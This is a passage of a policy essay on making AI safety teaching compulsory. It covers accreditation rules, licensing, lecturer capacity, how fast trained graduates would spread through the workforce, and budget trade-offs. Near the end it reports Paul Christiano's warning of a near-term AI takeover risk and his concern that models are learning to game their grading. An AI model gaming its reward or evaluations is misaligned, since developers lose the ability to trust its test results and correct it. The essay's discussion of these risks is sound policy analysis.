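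The effect of fellowships also depends on what these alumni would have done otherwise. If a strong machine learning engineer was already going to join a pretraining team, the fellowship didn't lead her there, and may have made her more careful once she arrived. If she had planned to work on medical software and discovered frontier labs through the fellowship, then it did lead her there. The near-miss study could test this with little extra work by recording capability jobs as a second outcome. If 5 per cent of fellows and 5 per cent of near misses took such jobs, fellowships would probably not be adding people to capability work on balance. If 10 per cent of fellows and 5 per cent of near misses did, donors would have to weigh the extra capability researchers against any gain in safety researchers that the study found.

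## Making safety teaching compulsory, and how soon it could matter

Elective safety courses probably reach no more than about 3 per cent of American graduates in subjects related to AI software. To reach the rest, somebody would have to make safety teaching compulsory. Accreditors, who decide which degrees meet professional standards, have the most direct power to do so, but universities, licensing bodies, employers and the societies that write model curricula have some too. Rules in the United States and Britain already require engineering students to learn about safety and ethics, but they mostly don't mention AI, and a university can satisfy them with very little teaching.

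One argument for compulsory teaching is fairness. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) points out that AI tools help beginners with routine work, but using them well takes skill in specifying and checking the work, which beginners lack. Students who have to learn this alone are likely to fall behind, and an elective mostly attracts those who already care.

### What accreditors require

ABET, an American non-profit, accredits degrees in engineering and computing. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) requires graduates to be able to design solutions "with consideration of public health, safety, and welfare". Software engineering degrees must also cover security, as well as verification and validation (checking that a program meets its specification and its users' needs). Neither the general criteria nor the software engineering criteria mention AI.

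Computing degrees follow a separate set of rules, ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025). Graduates must be able to make "informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles", and the curriculum must include security, privacy and the effects of computing on society. These headings are broad enough to cover either a hazard analysis of the shop's refund agent or an essay on copyright.

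ABET has also drafted its first rules for degrees in AI and machine learning. They require at least 42 credit hours of AI coursework and list seven fundamental topics, the last of which is "Ethics and responsible AI", but set no minimum time for any one topic. CSAB, the society that leads ABET's work on computing degrees, took on AI degrees in October 2024 (CSAB, 2025). ABET's computing commission approved the rules in July 2026, and a final vote was due on 6 November (CSAB, 2026). If they passed, they will take effect in autumn 2027, three years after CSAB took on AI degrees.

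These rules would apply only to degrees with AI or a similar term in the title. The commission has also proposed that every accredited computing degree cover the responsible use of AI, which would reach far more students (CSAB, 2026). A final decision is due in autumn 2027. "Use" is a weak word, because a lecturer could cover it by telling students when to double-check a chatbot, without discussing how to design a safe agent. The rule would also spread slowly, because ABET normally reviews a degree every six years. If reviewers began applying it in 2028–29, some universities wouldn't be checked until 2033–34. Accreditation is also voluntary, and many computer science departments do without it.

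In Britain, the Engineering Council sets the standards for engineering degrees. Its *Defining characteristics and Learning outcomes* (2020) requires honours graduates to analyse ethical concerns, use a risk management process and take a "holistic and proportionate approach" to security risks. AI doesn't appear among the 18 outcomes. The security outcome is the same for a technician's certificate as for a master's degree, and according to a note, students could in principle meet it in their first year at university.

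The outcomes may never name AI. The Engineering Council's *Close-out Report and Recommendations* (2025), by its working group on AI, advises against naming it because the coverage "would quickly be out of date" and other technologies would deserve equal mention. The group preferred a general reference to technological and societal change, with AI examples in the guidance. The Engineering Council's *Standards Review 2026* (2026) says new standards are still in draft and a public consultation is planned for early 2027.

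### How little can be enough

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) accredits British degrees on the Engineering Council's behalf, for up to five years at a time. Under IET's *Academic Accreditation Information Pack*, a degree can meet an outcome through a single module if the module explicitly assesses the outcome and students cannot pass without meeting it.

Suppose a project module has a pass mark of 40 out of 100 and awards 10 marks for a page on the project's risks. A student could skip the page and still pass, so the IET should reject the module as evidence that students meet the outcome on risk. If the university makes the page a separate task that everyone must pass, the same module can meet the outcome. The page might list risks such as a broken laptop and a sick teammate, because the outcome covers risks "associated with a particular project or activity". Ten hours'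 work on the page would be about 0.3 per cent of a 3,600-hour, three-year degree.

In its guidance, the IET also suggests teaching students to identify risks throughout the curriculum, and giving each outcome a significant share of the marks when one module assesses several. Universities can comply with the rule without following this guidance.

Chemical engineering has a precedent for a more specific rule. In December 2007 a runaway reaction at T2 Laboratories in Florida caused an explosion that killed four people. After investigating, the US Chemical Safety Board called on the American Institute of Chemical Engineers in 2009 to help add reactive hazards to degree courses, according to ISHN's *College chemical engineering curriculum toughened up thanks to CSB, AIHcE* (2012). In 2011 ABET changed its criteria to require students to learn about the hazards of chemical processes as well as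 how to design them. *Process Safety in the Classroom* reports that departments began revising their courses immediately, before reviewers started applying the rule in 2012–13.

The whole process took almost five years from the explosion, and the change in teaching was uneven. *Modernizing Satisfaction of the ABET/Aiche Process Safety Criterion* (2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 23 per cent of programmes had a dedicated class on process safety. The others presumably taught it within existing classes, which may work just as well, but the number of classes doesn't measure whether graduates design safer plants. Still, the rule is a good model for AI because it requires teaching about hazards without listing particular chemicals, so it hasn't become outdated. A similar clause for software engineering could require students to analyse the hazards of the systems they design, including those that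 use AI.

Universities can also make a course compulsory without waiting for an accreditor, though most haven't done so even for ethics. *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 250 computer science degrees around the world and found that only 33 per cent required an ethics course. Almost half of the universities offered none. AI courses often leave ethics out too. *How AI Ethics is Taught* (2026) looked at 955 AI-related syllabuses from top American universities and found AI ethics in 83 (about 9 per cent).

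Both counts could miss a short embedded module that the syllabus doesn't mention. They may also be a poor guide to small colleges, which *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* (2026) says most earlier research left out.

### Model curricula, licences and employers

Three professional societies, the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), publish guidelines on what a computer science degree should contain. The latest version, CS2023, divides the subject into 17 areas. AI is one of them and gets 12 of the 270 core hours, or 4.4 per cent. ACM's *Computer Science* (2025) includes an AI unit called "Applications and Societal Impact". In its summary, ACM (2024) says that most of the 17 areas now include ethics, but that the guidelines keep the compulsory core to a minimum.

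The guidelines are already becoming outdated. Work on them began in 2021, before ChatGPT, with a survey of 427 academics and 865 people in industry, according to *Communications of the ACM*. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* notes that even the most recent guidelines don't list verifying and governing autonomous AI agents among the skills every graduate should have. The separate software engineering guidelines are older still, and *WIP* (2026) calls for updating them to reflect 12 years of change in the industry.

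No university has to follow these guidelines. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) found no documented case of a university applying them to its whole curriculum, although it cites evidence that existing courses match them well. They are mainly useful to a safety teacher as an argument. For example, a lecturer who wants two hours to teach prompt injection can cite them to show a sceptical committee that ethics and security belong in the core.

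Licensing would reach people who never take a computing degree, such as self-taught programmers. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* observes that computing has no widely accepted equivalent of the civil engineer who is personally accountable for a design. The American council that sets engineering licence exams offered one in software engineering from 2013, but only 81 people took it and the council dropped it in 2019. Many states let companies' own employees do engineering work without a licence, so few programmers had a reason to sit the exam.

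Critics of licensing can also argue that nobody knows what to test. The ACM opposed licences for software engineers in 1999 as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* suggests a partial solution, which is to formally verify code instead of relying on one person's assurance that they have reviewed it. Verification wouldn't help with harms that nobody can yet write into a specification, such as bad advice about a smoking charger. A licence limited to high-risk uses, such as medical AI, seems more realistic than one for every programmer.

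Employers could act fastest, because they can change a job advert without a committee's permission. *A new college course proposal, "Living AI"* (VandeHei, 2026), by the chief executive of Axios, proposes that every college student take a constantly updated AI course each semester. Students would learn to use the newest models and debate questions such as who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. VandeHei doesn't ask for graduates who can test an agent. If large employers gave applicants a faulty agent and half an hour to find the fault, students would have a strong reason to learn to test agents, and universities would have a reason to teach them.

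### Teachers and timetables

*Educating the Agentic Engineer* calls training lecturers the "binding constraint", because lecturers can't teach students to supervise AI systems if they haven't learned to do it themselves. By a rough estimate, giving one module to each of the 216,000 Americans who graduate each year in subjects related to AI software would take about 3,100 classes of 70. A Harvard philosopher working part-time can handle about seven modules a year, so the country would need around 440 such specialists. Giving every student a full safety course instead would take about 1,500 lecturers, each teaching two courses a year. That is more than twice the number of technical workers counted in the whole AI safety field in 2025.

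Universities therefore can't rely on safety researchers to do the teaching. Ordinary programming lecturers could run a ready-made lab like Brown's, with a specialist available for questions. Accreditors could encourage this by checking lecturers' training as well as the syllabus. ABET has proposed something similar for chemical engineering lecturers, who would need to have had training in effective teaching within the past six years.

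Departments whose degrees are already full usually object that they lack time. However, a two-hour lab would take only 0.7 per cent of the 270 core hours in CS2023, and AI may be freeing some of the rest. Experts interviewed for *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) generally thought that degrees could shift from writing code from scratch towards evaluating and debugging AI-written code. They also wanted an introductory AI course to become compulsory. Safety exercises would fit well both in that course and in lessons on evaluating and debugging code.

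The major project that ABET already requires may be an even better place to teach safety. Students could do a hazard analysis of whatever they are building, as the Stuttgart students did after two hours of training. This would add work to the project but wouldn't require a new course.

### Slow committees

Weuts and colleagues warn that AI changes faster than universities can revise their curricula. In *Universities are failing this AI moment* (2026), Blekhman, a professor at the University of Chicago, describes the usual procedure as a task force, a report, a second committee to carry it out, a pilot and a review a year later. MIT's latest report on AI in teaching took eight months to write, and he doubts that its recommendations will still be relevant by the time anyone carries them out. Blekhman is writing about how students and researchers use AI, but safety teaching goes through the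 same committees.

The Engineering Council's working group is right that a standard naming today's AI risks would date quickly, but a committee could still require specific skills that last, such as finding hazards and testing safeguards, and let lecturers choose new examples every term. Students have been able to learn fault trees since the 1960s, and the method works on AI agents that nobody imagined then. Covering AI only in guidance would be weak, because universities can ignore guidance. The standard could require students to analyse at least one system whose behaviour its designers can't fully predict, which would include AI without listing products or attacks.

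### What AI companies want from universities

AI companies have a growing presence on campus. Blekhman reports that California State University renewed a $39 million contract with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT to its staff and almost half a million students, and that the University of Chicago offers everyone free access to Anthropic's Claude. Companies also fund research students and school materials, and their staff teach at universities such as Harvard.

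A software contract doesn't give a company control of the syllabus. At Cal State, 40 per cent of lecturers forbid or discourage AI use in class, so they don't feel bound to promote the product. But a company could still influence teaching indirectly. Students who learn on its tools may come to see its safeguards as normal, and a department that hopes for a donation may prefer lessons on using AI carefully to lessons on whether companies should slow down its development.

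Keeping companies out would also have drawbacks, because they know about unpublished failures and can pay for the computing that experiments need. Universities can reduce the risk by publishing what companies give them, refusing to let them veto course content, and having students test models from several companies. They could also ask each sponsor to let students publish the faults they find in its model, and consider any refusal when judging the gift.

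### How quickly trained graduates would spread

A student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate around 2030. Suppose that from then on every new AI engineer has had safety training, the workforce stays the same size, and newcomers replace 8 per cent of it each year. If trained and untrained engineers are equally likely to leave, the untrained share falls to 92 per cent of its previous level each year. After three years, at the end of 2032, the trained share would be 22 per cent (1 − 0.92³ ≈ 0.22), and after five years it would be 34 per cent.

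A more general formula is

trained share = p × [1 − ((1 − r) ÷ (1 + g))ⁿ]

Here p is the share of newcomers who have had the training, r is the share of staff who leave each year, g is the workforce's yearly growth and n is the number of years. The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% leave, no growth, all newcomers trained | 22% | 34% | 57% |
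| The same, but only 4% leave | 12% | 18% | 34% |
| The same as the first row, but half of newcomers trained | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| The same as the first row, but with 10% growth a year | 41% | 59% | 83% |

The third row is probably closer to reality than the first, because many AI engineers are self-taught or studied abroad. Fast growth helps only if companies hire new graduates, and recently they have preferred experienced people.

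Engineers also do not always use the training they have had. Suppose training raises the share of engineers who test their agents for prompt injection from 50 to 60 per cent. Once 34 per cent of the workforce has been trained, the share of all engineers who test rises only to 53.4 per cent. But a team may need just one person who knows what to ask for. If 22 per cent of engineers are trained and they are spread at random across teams, about 71 per cent of five-person teams include at least one trained engineer (1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 0.71).

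A lab for final-year students in spring 2027 would avoid the four-year delay. It would reach people who start work that summer, so the table's three years would end in 2029 instead of 2032. That is a good reason to put the first new lessons at the end of the degree, even if students would ideally learn to look for hazards from the beginning.

Courses for current staff work faster still. Suppose employers train a fifth of their untrained engineers every year from 2027, while 8 per cent of staff leave each year and untrained people replace them until 2030. By the end of 2029, 46 per cent of the workforce would be trained, before anyone who started university in 2026 had graduated. If all newcomers from 2030 had also been trained, the share would reach 78 per cent by the end of 2032, compared with 22 per cent from degrees alone. Getting employers to train that many people would be hard, for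 the same reasons they skip safety tests.

### If the next three years are decisive

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. If he is right about the timing, the critical period will come by November 2029, while a first-year student of 2026 is still at university, and even a perfect accreditation rule will come too late.

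His warning also changes who needs the training. Christiano worries that companies reward models for high scores instead of real help, and that the models are learning to game the grading. The people who can do something about this are those who design training and tests at frontier labs, or who check the labs' work from outside. They are a tiny part of the AI workforce, so the percentages in the table hardly matter on this view. A two-week course for a few hundred of them could do more good than a lab class for every student in the country, if the course taught them something they didn't know and their employers let them act on it.

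But a takeover by 2030 isn't certain, even if the risk is high. If it doesn't happen, people will probably have to manage AI systems far more capable than today's, and a country that stopped training students in 2026 would have few new engineers ready to do it. The work could last for decades, as it has in aviation and chemical engineering, which still need hazard analysis because companies keep building new aircraft and plants. AI may eventually do much of this work, though someone would still have to decide which risks are acceptable.

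The chance that training comes too late raises the effective cost of teaching students. Suppose a short lab costs $20 per student and one student in four goes on to build AI systems, so training each future AI engineer costs $80. Suppose also that giving the same lab to a working engineer costs $160, mostly in paid time. If q is the probability that the decisive events come before the students start work, the cost of each engineer trained in time is $80 ÷ (1 − q). If q is 20 per cent, that is $100, so teaching students is the better investment. At 50 per cent the two options cost the same, and at 80 per cent teaching students costs $400 per engineer trained in time. The comparison leaves out the students' longer careers, which favour teaching them if safety work lasts for decades.

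People with different forecasts should therefore divide a budget differently:

| | If the next three years are decisive | If safety work lasts for decades |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | No new money for training future engineers | Modest, steady funding, mainly to train teachers |
| Degrees | Short labs for final-year and master's students in 2027 | Compulsory modules, accreditation rules and training for lecturers |
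| Mid-career training | Most of the budget, starting with people who train and test frontier models | Regular courses as AI systems change |

The case for teaching AI safety in schools depends most on its long-term effects. A pupil who is 12 in 2026 will finish a four-year degree around 2036. Under the table's first set of assumptions, training that began with that pupil's year group would reach 57 per cent of the workforce by about 2045. School lessons can also help pupils use AI carefully in the meantime, which is a separate reason to pay for them.

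Mid-career training makes sense on either view. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* recommends that governments fund continuing education, rather than occasional retraining, so that workers keep adapting. It also suggests national AI academies for students, professionals and executives. Setting up an academy could take years, but an employer could use a university's existing lab next month.

For someone who takes the three-year warning seriously, experts' time may be the scarcest resource. A safety researcher who spends 200 hours on a new course loses about five weeks of research. If the course trains 30 people who will test frontier models next year, that could be time very well spent. If it is for first-year students, an ordinary lecturer should probably write it, with the researcher spending a day checking it for mistakes.
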